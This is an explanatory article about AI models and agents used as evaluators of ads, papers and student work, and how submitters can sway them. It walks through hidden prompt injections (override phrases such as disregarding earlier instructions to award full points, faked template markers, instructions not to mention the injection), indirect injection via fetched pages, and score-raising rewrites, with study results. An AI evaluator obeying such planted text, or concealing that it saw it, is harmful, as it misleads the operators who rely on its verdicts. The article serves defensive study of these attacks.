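# AI agents as evaluators, and how the content they grade can sway them

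## What AI evaluators do and where they decide

Online platforms check advertisements before running them, and an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a web browser) can do the checking. Suppose a company wants to advertise a dietary supplement. The agent opens the landing page (the page the advertisement links to), compares its claims with the platform's rules, and approves or rejects the advertisement. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a roughly similar process. Meta's review relies mainly on automated tools, may cover the landing page, usually finishes within 24 hours, and can miss violations. Meta does not say in that document whether the tools are language models.

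When an AI agent reviews advertisements, it reads a page written by the advertiser, who wants approval. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page with a hidden message for an AI ad reviewer. The group knew of no earlier real-world detection of this kind.

### Terms and notation

An AI evaluator is a language model or agent that reads material and returns a score, label, ranking or approval. Research papers mostly call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". The submission is the material it assesses, such as a paper, an advertisement, a job application or another model's answer. The criteria are the instructions and scoring rules that the operator gives the evaluator. The verdict is the evaluator's output, which is the basis for a decision. Merit is the quality that the operator wants the verdict to measure, such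 as whether a paper is sound or an advertisement complies with policy.

An evaluator E takes criteria c and a submission x and returns a verdict v, written v = E(c, x). *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also defines the basic case as a mapping from an item and a supplied context to a verdict. The formula has no term for merit, so the evaluator has to infer it from x, which the submitter wrote.

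A verdict can properly change when the criteria change. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertisement-review system, built by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities, that returns a yes-or-no label for each policy along with its reasoning. One advertisement promised to teach six years of elementary-school mathematics in 15 days. One model generated an argument that this broke the rules, a second generated a defense of it as rhetoric, and a third labeled it a violation under a newer policy on tutoring. Old advertisements that complied with the earlier rules can violate the new ones without a word in them changing. Manipulation, by contrast, changes the verdict by altering the content without altering its merit.

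The function takes three forms, which Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguish by the number of items that go in:

- Scoring one item: v = E(c, x). The evaluator reads an essay and returns 7 out of 10.
- Comparing two: v = E(c, x₁, x₂). It reads two chatbot answers to the same question and returns "the second".
- Ranking many: v = E(c, x₁, …, xₙ). It reads a search query and twenty web pages and returns the pages in order of relevance.

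*InsertRank* (2025) explains that search engineers can build a ranking from any of the three, since scores and pairwise preferences also yield an order. The form matters to a submitter because a scored item has to clear a threshold, while a ranked item has to beat other items. Any place a ranked item gains without merit therefore pushes a competitor down.

### One assessment, step by step

The supplement advertisement passes through six steps. First the agent collects the advertisement's image and text, the landing page, and perhaps the advertiser's record. Software then converts the page into something a model can process, usually extracted text, a screenshot or both. These can differ because the extracted text may include words that no visitor sees on the screen.

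Third, the operator's software combines the converted page with the criteria. The model receives the platform's rules and the advertiser's text as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text or image that it processes. Labels can mark where the submission begins, but the model still has to use them to tell instructions from evidence, and its basic design doesn't guarantee that it will.

Then the model generates its reasoning and verdict. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to write a step-by-step analysis of an answer, then rate it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A model generates each token from all the text before it, so the analysis affects the score, and a submission that sways the analysis can sway the score too. In the fifth step, an ordinary program extracts the number. In the last step, a rule determines what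 happens next, for example that every advertisement scoring 7 or more will run.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a working example in which an evaluator grades a record of another AI agent's attempt at a web task. The evaluator receives the goal, the agent's actions and its reasoning at each step, a structured text version of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. The evidence therefore includes the agent's own account of what it was doing. The evaluator answers set questions, including whether the agent went in loops, whether it caused unwanted side effects and whether it succeeded. A parser then extracts the answers from marked fields.

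### What an agent adds

A plain evaluator works only from c and x. If a page claims that a dosage matches current prescribing information, the evaluator must either remember the correct dosage or guess. An agent can look it up. You et al. describe the agent's evaluation as a loop. The agent starts from a state s₀ that holds the submission and any initial context. At each step t, it takes an action aₜ (fetch a document, run some code, inspect a file), receives an observation oₜ, and updates its state to sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). When it stops at step T, it forms the verdict v = g(s_T) from everything it has gathered.

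*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses AI agents to grade answers written by AI search systems. Each task has its own agent, which takes the answer and its cited sources, checks one narrow criterion at a time, and combines the results in a tree to produce one score.

This should make bluffing harder, since the agent can now check claims about the outside world against outside evidence. You et al. compared five agentic evaluators on three benchmarks that test agreement with stated preferences, and found that the extra machinery helped in some cases but not in others. Every document the agent fetches also becomes input, and the submitter may control some of those documents, so x is no longer a fixed packet that the operator can inspect in advance. An agent may also have permission to act on its verdict, for example by publishing the advertisement or suspending the account, in which case a bad verdict takes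 effect before anyone reads it.

### Why organisations delegate, and to what

The most obvious reason to use AI evaluators is volume. In its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google says it blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion advertisements that year, far more than human staff could read, and credits tools built on its Gemini model with much better detection. Speed also matters. PPC Land, a trade news site, noted that Google now describes its enforcement as stopping advertisements before they reach a user rather than removing them afterwards, which means the advertiser's campaign must wait for the review to finish.

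The other reasons to use AI evaluators are cost and consistency. You et al. point out that human assessment is slow and expensive and that human assessors disagree with one another, sometimes by a lot. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. The models agreed with each other more closely than the examiners did (0.71 against 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though most of the gap came from three answers on a point that the grading rules left open. The sample is tiny, and models that agree may share a mistake.

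The main uses differ in what the submitter stands to gain:

- In peer review, the evaluator assesses a scientific manuscript; Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, describes a review system in crisis and AI as a possible remedy with problems of its own.
- In advertising, the evaluator decides whether a campaign runs.
- In moderation, it applies a platform's rules to users' posts, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that settle easy cases and supply human moderators with reasons on hard ones.
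- In ranking, it orders search results or products, and the submitter gains visibility.
- In hiring, the submission is a job application and the prize is a place on a shortlist.
- In grading, it awards marks to students; *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests whether evaluators can give partial credit to real mathematical solutions, and reports that even strong ones struggle.
- In AI development, it scores other models' answers, and developers use the scores to compare models, filter data and supply the reward signal in training.

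### Agreement with people, and its limits

Delegating these decisions to AI evaluators would be indefensible if their verdicts were poor, so researchers compare them with human verdicts. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

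AI evaluators agree well with people on ordinary material. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and human experts scored the same 1,994 answers against reference answers. The experts agreed with each other at an average κ of 0.801, and 27 of the models met the paper's standard for human-level judgement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports κ between 0.77 and 0.84 on three scoring dimensions, within the range for pairs of its human annotators. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluator labelling undesirable behaviour in model responses matched individual people on 86.7% of labels, compared with 88.9% between people. The median κ across ten studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) is 0.78.

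Average agreement can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three models on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus was κ = 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 by criterion. Agreement also depends on how the human verdict is defined. One evaluator in the healthcare review matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

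A larger problem is that an agreement rate is an average over a particular sample, and nobody wrote these samples to mislead the evaluator. The answers in Han and colleagues' test came from four language models responding to questions normally. A submitter with a stake in the verdict looks for the rare item on which the evaluator and humans disagree, and if he finds one he can submit it, or things like it, repeatedly. An evaluator could agree with experts on 99% of ordinary pages and still approve every page from someone who has found the remaining 1%. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) described robustness to such adversaries as largely unverified in real applications, despite strong agreement on standard benchmarks.

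*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automatic evaluators that decide whether a chatbot's output is harmful, a task on which earlier work had reported high agreement with people. On outputs produced by adversarial prompts, the evaluators did on average only slightly better than a coin flip when checked against 6,642 human-verified labels. This result probably overstates the everyday problem. The sample contains only outputs that another automatic evaluator had already flagged as harmful, which removes most of the easy cases, and the evaluators were specialised classifiers, some of them old. However, unusual text was enough to cause this poor performance, even though none of the attack methods was designed to deceive the evaluator.

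### Three kinds of fault

Errors in a verdict have different causes and need different remedies. A numerical score v for a submission x can be written as v = m(x) + b(x) + ε, where m(x) is the score the submission deserves on its merits, b(x) is the error that depends on the submission, and ε is the remaining error.

The term ε is random error, such as when the evaluator gives the same page a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. Averaging several runs reduces it. It favours no one in the long run, so nobody can rely on it to raise their score.

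The term b(x) is a standing bias, an error that recurs whenever a submission has a particular feature. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studies one such bias, in which the language of two texts affects which one the evaluator prefers. Averaging doesn't remove this kind of error, and a high correlation with human scores can hide it. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical evaluator that scores everything 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores is excellent, at 0.95, but its agreement with them (κ) is a mediocre 0.45.

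Exploitable influence exists when a submitter can turn x into some x′ of equal merit and reliably get a better verdict. Submitters can exploit a standing bias toward long answers by padding, but they cannot exploit uniform harshness. Exploitable influence also includes evaluator responses that no ordinary submission would trigger, such as obeying an instruction planted in the text, and these do not show up in b(x) until someone tries to trigger them. Operators can measure a fixed bias and subtract it, but submitters who adapt will respond to the correction.

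Giving the same verdict when asked again is weak evidence that a model resists influence. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 100 pairs of answers to compare. The verdicts barely moved when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked the models to reconsider. When a follow-up message argued for the losing answer, the models reversed 49% of their verdicts. But in a balanced version, where the message favoured one answer regardless of the first verdict, 19.4% of verdicts changed, and they moved towards the favoured answer no more than under neutral reconsideration. The messages easily made the models change their verdicts, but did not clearly steer them towards a particular answer. The researchers also applied this pressure in conversation after the verdict, which few submitters can do.

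### Basic measures

Two of the measures describe wrong decisions. A false approval passes a submission that should fail, and a false rejection fails one that should pass. Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 advertisements, of which 900 comply with policy and 100 are scams. If it wrongly rejects 18 compliant advertisements and wrongly approves 5 scams, its false rejection rate is 2%, its false approval rate is 5%, and 97.7% of its verdicts are correct. If the scammers then rewrite their pages so that 60 get through, the false approval rate rises to 60%, but overall accuracy falls only to 92.2% because most of the advertisements are compliant. A platform that tracked only accuracy might mistake this for normal variation.

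The attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the verdict as the attacker intended. Studies define success differently, which can change the rate considerably. If every scam that passes counts, the rate above is 60 out of 100. But five of those scams passed before they were rewritten, and excluding them gives 55 out of 95, or 58%. The rate for the same evaluator will be higher if the attacker can try ten versions of each page and a success is counted when any one of them passes.

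Score inflation, E(c, x′) − E(c, x), is the rise in a score that manipulation causes while merit stays the same. It is averaged over repeated runs so that random error isn't mistaken for an effect. Its practical effect depends on where the threshold lies. If the pass mark is 7, half a point of inflation is enough for a submission at 6.8 to pass, but one at 4 still fails.

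## Instructions hidden in the material under review

A submitter can try to inflate a score by writing an instruction to the evaluator into the submission. The landing page for the dietary supplement, for example, might include a sentence telling any AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. A human reviewer would find that sentence suspicious, but a language model may obey it instead of assessing it as content. Researchers call the planted text a prompt injection, even if the evaluator ignores it.

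### Why a submission can give orders

The model receives the criteria and the submission in a single sequence of tokens, although the notation v = E(c, x) shows them as separate inputs. A standard language model has no separate channel for instructions. Database software can take a command and a customer's name through different channels, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the software treats it as a name and doesn't run it.

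Instead, formatting and training have to separate the operator's instructions from the material under review. The software labels each part by its origin, and the developer trains the model on examples in which it follows the operator's passages and treats the rest as material. The resulting habit can be strong, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, cite work showing that models can internally represent injected text as coming from whichever role it imitates. A model may therefore treat a passage that sounds like the operator as if the operator had written it.

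Suppose the planted sentence is an instruction to give full marks. The model receives it with the rest of the page, and it can influence every token of the analysis and score that follow. If it outweighs the criteria, the model writes a 10. The parser extracts the 10 and the approval rule acts on it, and neither program can distinguish it from a 10 that the submission deserved.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, measured attention in a small model, Qwen3-4B, while it graded student answers. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each earlier passage as it generates the next token. When they added an instruction to award full marks, attention to the grading rubric fell by about 0.001 per sentence, from a normal range of 0.005 to 0.015, while attention to other passages fell by only about 0.0002. The injected text drew more attention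 than the rubric did. This fits the idea that the injection competes with the rubric, but attention can't be the whole explanation, because the defensive instruction that drew the most attention was not the one that weakened the injection most.

### What people see and what the model receives

An instruction in plain sight is risky for the submitter if a person also reads the submission. Submitters can often avoid this risk because people and models read different versions of the same file.

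A PDF stores instructions for drawing a page, including which characters to draw, where and in what font. A viewer follows them to display the page, while an extraction program only collects the characters. A character can therefore reach the model without being legible on the page. Web pages have the same gap, since a browser doesn't display everything in a page's source. The gap is older than language models. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, cite earlier security research on PDFs that show people one text and give online services another, and work showing that different PDF programs read different content from the same page.

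Extracting plain text also removes evidence, because it usually keeps the words but loses their position, font and visibility. A sentence that no reader could see then looks like any other. Any filter that runs afterwards has to judge the sentence by its wording alone, even though it was suspicious because it was invisible. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built a collection of 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and ran PromptGuard, an existing injection detector, on the extracted text. It had low recall, missing most of the injections.

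Giving the model a screenshot of the page keeps out text that the page never displays. But an image can also contain instructions, and checking only the screenshot will miss whatever else is in the page's file. Some differences between the screenshot and the file are innocent, such as image descriptions for blind users, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Hiding an instruction only matters if a person looks at the page, so where a platform approves pages with no human reader, an instruction in ordinary visible type could work just as well.

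### Evaluators that fetch their own material

Security researchers distinguish direct injection, where the instruction is in the user's prompt, from indirect injection, where it is in an outside source such as an email or a web page. An injection in a submission is normally indirect. Indirect injections can reach a non-agent evaluator only through the submission, but they can also reach an agent through documents it fetches.

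Suppose the supplement page contains no hidden instructions but cites a dosage study at another address, which the advertiser also controls. The agent opens the study to check the claim and finds a passage stating that the dosage has already passed review and needs no further checks. This passage is an observation oₜ that becomes part of the agent's next state sₜ₊₁, and every later action and the verdict depend on that state. The injection can therefore raise the score without mentioning it, by stopping the agent from looking at evidence that would have lowered it.

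According to Dong and colleagues, such cases are harder to monitor than injections in a chat because the text sits among material from several sources, may turn up late in the task, and may call for an action that looks harmless. In the more difficult settings of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 34.6% against the larger Qwen3.5-27B. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's side task, so these rates don't measure score inflation.

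The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint rate an AI that can only summarise pages as low-risk and one that can send emails or make payments as a high-impact target. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that can publish an advertisement or suspend a rival's account is a more valuable target than one that writes a recommendation for a human reviewer.

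### From test injections to real pages

*Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability* (Lermen and Kvapil, December 2023) showed that instructions injected into the graded text could change a model grader's scores. In one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated ten short texts about fruit from 1 to 5 for humour. Adding a request for a high score raised GPT-3.5's average from 2.9 to 4.1. GPT-4 ignored the request, averaging 2.1 without it and 2.0 with it, and in one case wrote that the instruction was not part of the joke. But when the added text imitated the end of the grading task and the start of another, GPT-4 gave all ten texts a 5.

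In another test, the grading template clearly marked where each submission began and ended. The planted text copied those markers, appeared to close the submission, and then presented a much easier problem as the one to grade. The grader accepted 14 of 15 answers, up from 8 of 15. The samples were tiny and the attackers knew the template, so the results are little guide to how often this would work. They do show that markers in ordinary text are weak protection against someone who can copy them.

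In 2024 researchers began to optimise injections automatically instead of writing them by hand. One attack from that year, included in a survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, makes an evaluator select the attacker's chosen answer.

Injections have since appeared outside experiments, as on the scam page that Unit 42 found. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes an investigation that found hidden prompts in 17 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 conference hid prompts of their own to catch reviewers who use AI. Help Net Security reports that Google scanned an archive of the public web containing 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell from this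 increase how common they are. Many of the injections that Google found were pranks or harmless guidance for AI readers, and neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### The Wharton grading study

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran a large and careful test of whether planted instructions still work on strong models. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, they had AI models grade papers with and without such instructions.

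The researchers used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers drawn at random from the top 10,000 on the preprint site SSRN. The rubric had five criteria: clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality. Each was worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total between 0 and 10. The researchers anchored scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for an injection to raise them.

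The researchers tested a concise injection and a verbose one. The concise one was a single sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and give full points. The verbose one was a long paragraph that claimed absolute authority, demanded a perfect score on every criterion, and told the model not to mention the message. They placed each injection at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, and compared the resulting six conditions with a control that had no injection.

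The frontier evaluators were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which was tested both without reasoning and with a little. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, served as a comparison. Each evaluator graded each paper ten times per condition, for a total of 1,440 grades per condition. The study's total of roughly 40,000 trials matches the count for the four frontier configurations alone (4 configurations × 7 conditions × 1,440 grades = 40,320).

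Injections raised the frontier models' pooled scores by about 2.6 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale. The effect was statistically significant but would rarely matter to a grade. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, or about 2 points out of 10, which is enough to move a paper from well below a typical pass mark to above it.

The injections affected one frontier model much more than the others. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed in any condition, and neither configuration of GPT-5.2 changed its scores enough to matter. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the long research papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the verbose injection came at the beginning or in the middle, although injections at the end had little or no effect. An operator who relied only on the frontier average when choosing Gemini 3 Pro to grade research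 papers would have underestimated the effect of the earlier placements roughly fourfold.

The verbose injection had more than twice the effect of the concise one on the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The effect of position varied by model. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to injections at the end of the paper, where Gemini 3 Pro was least vulnerable. A model could therefore pass a test that uses one injection in one place but fail a test with different wording or placement.

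The ten repeats are a strength because they separate the effect of the injection from ordinary variation between runs. But the study covers only two unoptimised plain-text injections. It doesn't cover injections in other languages or inside images, and the researchers warn that more sophisticated attacks could have a larger effect.

### Resistance without a warning

The frontier models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted well, mentioned it in 0.1% of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro, which resisted least among the frontier models, mentioned it in roughly 2.7%. So how often a model reports injections does not indicate how well it resists them.

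Models mentioned the concise injection more often than the verbose one (2.3% against 0.6%). The verbose injection also told models not to mention it, and they may have sometimes followed that instruction even in trials where the score didn't change. Short injections may also be easier to notice. Models mentioned 4.1% of injections in the middle of a paper, but only 0.1% of those at either end.

Failing to report an injection causes problems for the operator even when the evaluator's score is right. Suppose an advertising platform's evaluator reads 1,000 pages with injections and judges every one correctly. At the Wharton rate, the platform gets about 14 warnings. The submitters of the other 986 pages have tried to rig the review without penalty, so they can revise the text and try again. The platform doesn't know how many attempts it faces or whether they are increasing. If it later switches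 to a cheaper model, attempts that used to fail may start to succeed, and the platform will be unprepared. It also loses evidence relevant to its decision, since an advertiser who plants instructions for the reviewer is probably worth a closer look.

If a review contains no warning, the submission may be clean, or it may contain an injection that failed or one that succeeded. Wanjura and colleagues advise operators not to rely on the evaluator's own reports and to have another model check the transcripts when the stakes are high.

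A model may register an injection internally even when it neither reports nor resists it. Dong and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations before it writes anything, to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They tested eight open-weight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from their training data, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet some of these models often followed the injections. The researchers call this mismatch a knowledge–action gap, though "knowledge" may be too strong a word, since some of the probes tracked surface cues, such as a tool result that looks like a set of instructions, more closely than anything like a judgement of risk.

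### Results on newer models

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are newer than the Wharton models. The evaluators compared pairs of answers, one better than the other, with a note addressed to the evaluator added at the end of the worse one. The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts for Opus 5.5, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 2.3% for both Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, it reversed 77.3%. All the evaluators had an instruction to ignore claims about grading, so the low figures are for evaluators with a light defense.

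The injection backfired on some models. Haiku 5.5 picked the right answer 74.6% of the time without the note and 88.1% of the time when the wrong answer carried it, which suggests that Haiku counted the note against the answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it had a defensive instruction. Explicit orders to award full marks lowered the average score it gave by about 3% of the scale.

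Penalising an injection seems sensible as long as only the submitter could have written it. But on many web pages other people can add text, for instance in customer reviews, so a competitor might plant a clumsy instruction on a rival's page to get it marked down. Neither study tested this, but an evaluator that penalises injections has to consider who wrote them.

Subramanian's result extends the Wharton finding to late-2026 models, but only for simple injections. Subramanian wrote fixed notes for the test, gave each model a single run, and had the evaluators only compare pairs.

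### Why the studies disagree

Other studies report results that are hard to reconcile with a shift of 2.6 percentage points. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), where the grading prompt had no protection, an injection raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least 2. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) attacked five models, including GPT-4 and small open ones, with success rates of up to 73.8%. Li, Filippov and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on five graders, using 3,000 real student answers to 30 questions, and on average 56.9% of attempts succeeded.

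*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions swayed some models much more than others. Twelve models reviewed 898 machine-learning papers, first unaltered and then with a one-line instruction that the model could read but a person could not. Among papers that had first scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the scores of 9.5% of them with GPT-5.4 and about 76% with Gemini 3 Flash.

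Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counted.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wanjura and colleagues | average change in score | +2.6 percentage points for frontier models, nearly +20 for GPT-4o mini |
| *Machine-Assisted Grading* | average change in score | +6.43 points out of 27 |
| Maloyan and Namiot | share of scores that moved by 2 points or more, or of verdicts that changed | up to 73.8% |
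| Li, Filippov and colleagues | share of scores that rose at all | 56.9% on average |
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | share of scores below 8 that rose at all | 9.5% for GPT-5.4, about 76% for Gemini 3 Flash |
| Subramanian | share of correct verdicts that became wrong | 0.4–2.3% for the newest models, 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B |

Counting any rise in score as a success produces high success rates from small effects. In one of the defended tests by Li, Filippov and colleagues, an attack raised 73% of GPT-5-mini's scores, but the average gain was only 12% of the scale. Maloyan and Namiot's definition doesn't specify a direction, so an attack that lowered a score by 2 points would count as a success. Still, different definitions of success can't explain all the differences between results. Even with a defensive instruction in place, explicit orders raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model,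 by an average of 55% of the scale, while Claude's scores fell slightly in the same test.

Several of the newer small models that Li, Xiong and colleagues tested resisted the injection well. It raised between 8% and 22% of low scores with GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the conference, and between 9% and 13% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Qwen3-235B, a model of 235 billion parameters, it raised between 29% and 46%. People usually attribute vulnerability to small model size, and the Wharton group warns operators about smaller models, but the only small model in its study, GPT-4o mini, was also the oldest, dating from July 2024.

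In comparisons within one family, size also had only a modest effect. Maloyan and Namiot's basic injection succeeded 66.7% of the time against a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and 57.5% against one with 27 billion, but with a more sophisticated, search-based attack the gap shrank to 1.5 points. Subramanian found the opposite trend in the Kev models, which return a probability without writing any text. The note reversed 23% of correct verdicts at 0.8 billion parameters, 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion. Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B are the same size and come from the same base model, yet the note reversed 32% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 77% of Qwen3.5-4B's. How the developer trained the model appears to matter more than its size.

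A model's release date and accuracy don't reliably predict whether it will resist hidden instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out in May 2026, two months after GPT-5.4, and the injection still raised about three-quarters of its low scores. Among the 14 models of the Kev type that Subramanian tested, DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide judged ordinary pairs about equally well, but the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and 49% of Mercury-Decide's.

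The task makes some difference, though it's hard to say how. Both studies that counted any rise in score tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5-mini, explicit orders raised 10% to 20% of low scores on research papers, and 54% of scores on student answers despite a defensive instruction. With Gemini 3 Flash, the share fell from about 76% on papers to 56% on student answers. The two studies used different injections as well as different material, so this comparison can't isolate the task. Li, Xiong and colleagues' study allows a cleaner comparison, because it tested GPT-4o mini with the same injection and rating scale on papers from different years of the same conference, ICLR. The injection raised 92% of low scores for the 2023 papers and 26% for the 2025 papers. The researchers don't explain the drop, but it shows why any single figure is unreliable as a model's rate.

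Li, Filippov and colleagues varied the kind of attack while keeping the graders and questions the same, so its effect is the clearest. With a defensive instruction in the criteria, explicit orders raised only 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. A long series of invented grading examples, in which student answers received full marks whatever their quality, raised 40% of scores. Unlike explicit orders, these examples resemble the sample gradings that teachers often supply to show a model how strict to be, so the grader may treat them as part of the criteria.

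The Wharton group and Subramanian both tested mainly text that openly addresses the evaluator, which developers have had years to train models to resist. Their low figures are good evidence that recent Claude and GPT models resist such text, but much weaker evidence that they resist injections that don't look like orders.

The evidence is mixed on whether automatic optimisation closes the gap. Li, Filippov and colleagues also had a language model rewrite its injection over many rounds, but this did worse overall than their handwritten orders. The grader returned only a number, so the attacking model had no information about why an attempt had failed. Dong and colleagues used a similar search against agents and found injections that worked on Gemma-4-31B, which they had chosen because fixed injections rarely succeeded against it. None of these studies tested an optimised attack on Opus 5.5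 or GPT-5.6 as graders, so it is still unknown how far these models' resistance extends beyond simple notes.

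## Wording and presentation that raise a score

A submitter can also raise a score without giving the evaluator any instructions. The supplement company could keep the same product, dosage and evidence but rewrite its landing page to make the facts sound better established. A presentation-only edit like this changes the wording, framing or layout of a submission but not its merit. The page contains no instructions, so training the model to ignore prompt injections may not help. An operator would also struggle to forbid such edits, because nearly everyone revises their wording before submitting.

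### When a higher score is unearned

If a score rises after an edit, either the edit improved the submission or the evaluator responded to something other than merit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, give a condition for telling these apart. They write V(x) for the score that a consensus of responsible expert reviewers would give a manuscript x, and f(x) for the AI reviewer's score. In the earlier notation, V is the merit term m(x), and f is E(c, x) with the criteria held fixed. An edit that turns x into x′ leaves merit unchanged if

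|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε allows for the ordinary noise in human peer review. If f(x′) is nevertheless much higher than f(x), merit can't account for the rise, so f must be responding to something else. The researchers also require x′ to read like normal scientific writing, since odd text might attract attention.

Human reviewers often disagree, and a large ε allows edits that make a paper slightly better, so a small rise in f could be deserved. The argument therefore works only when f rises by clearly more than ε.

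It also depends on V staying constant, which the researchers assumed but did not measure. They changed only the abstract, reasoning that a new abstract leaves the experiments, analyses and conclusions unchanged.

### Rewording the abstract

The team, mostly at the University of Oxford, collected 100 papers. Forty were human-written papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected in 2025, 40 were AI-generated papers that the Agents4Science conference rejected, and 20 were medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model rewrote each abstract several times, and the researchers kept the versions that an AI reviewer rated higher. The abstract made up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text.

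The study tested three kinds of rewrite. One kept the meaning exactly, one produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one overstated the paper's contributions. An AI reviewer then wrote eight reviews of the original paper and eight of the edited one, with ratings out of 10. A rewrite counted as a success if the average rating rose and a one-sided rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another, gave p < 0.05.

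For about 38% of the 80 conference papers, the best of the three rewrites succeeded. Luck can't explain that figure, since three tries at a 5% threshold would produce a false success for at most 15% of papers. The paper's looser count, which includes any rise in score, exceeds 60%, but it is much weaker evidence because the best of three rewrites could beat the original by chance in up to three-quarters of papers even if rewriting had no effect.

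Successful rewrites raised the average rating by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages exclude failed rewrites. If 38% of rewrites succeeded with each model and the rest gained nothing, the average gain over all papers would be about half a point with Gemini and a third of a point with GPT. That is still enough to matter near the acceptance threshold, because a 5 on the ICLR scale is marginally below it and a 6 is marginally above it.

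GPT 5.4 Mini resisted hidden instructions fairly well in the study by Li, Xiong and colleagues. Rewording seems to have swayed it more often, even under a stricter definition of success. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the hidden instruction was a single fixed sentence, while the reworded abstracts were the best of many attempts. Still, they suggest that resistance to instructions and resistance to wording are different properties.

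More than half of the attempts to raise the AI reviewer's score succeeded on papers it had clearly rejected, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. On borderline papers, fewer than 30% succeeded, with a gain of about 0.75. Some of the difference may be regression to the mean, because a paper with unusually low first ratings tends to score higher when rated again, even if no one has edited it.

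Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked at the separate scores for soundness, contribution and presentation. Soundness covers the validity of the methods and whether the evidence supports the claims. All three rose, but soundness and contribution rose more than presentation, the score an abstract could most plausibly improve.

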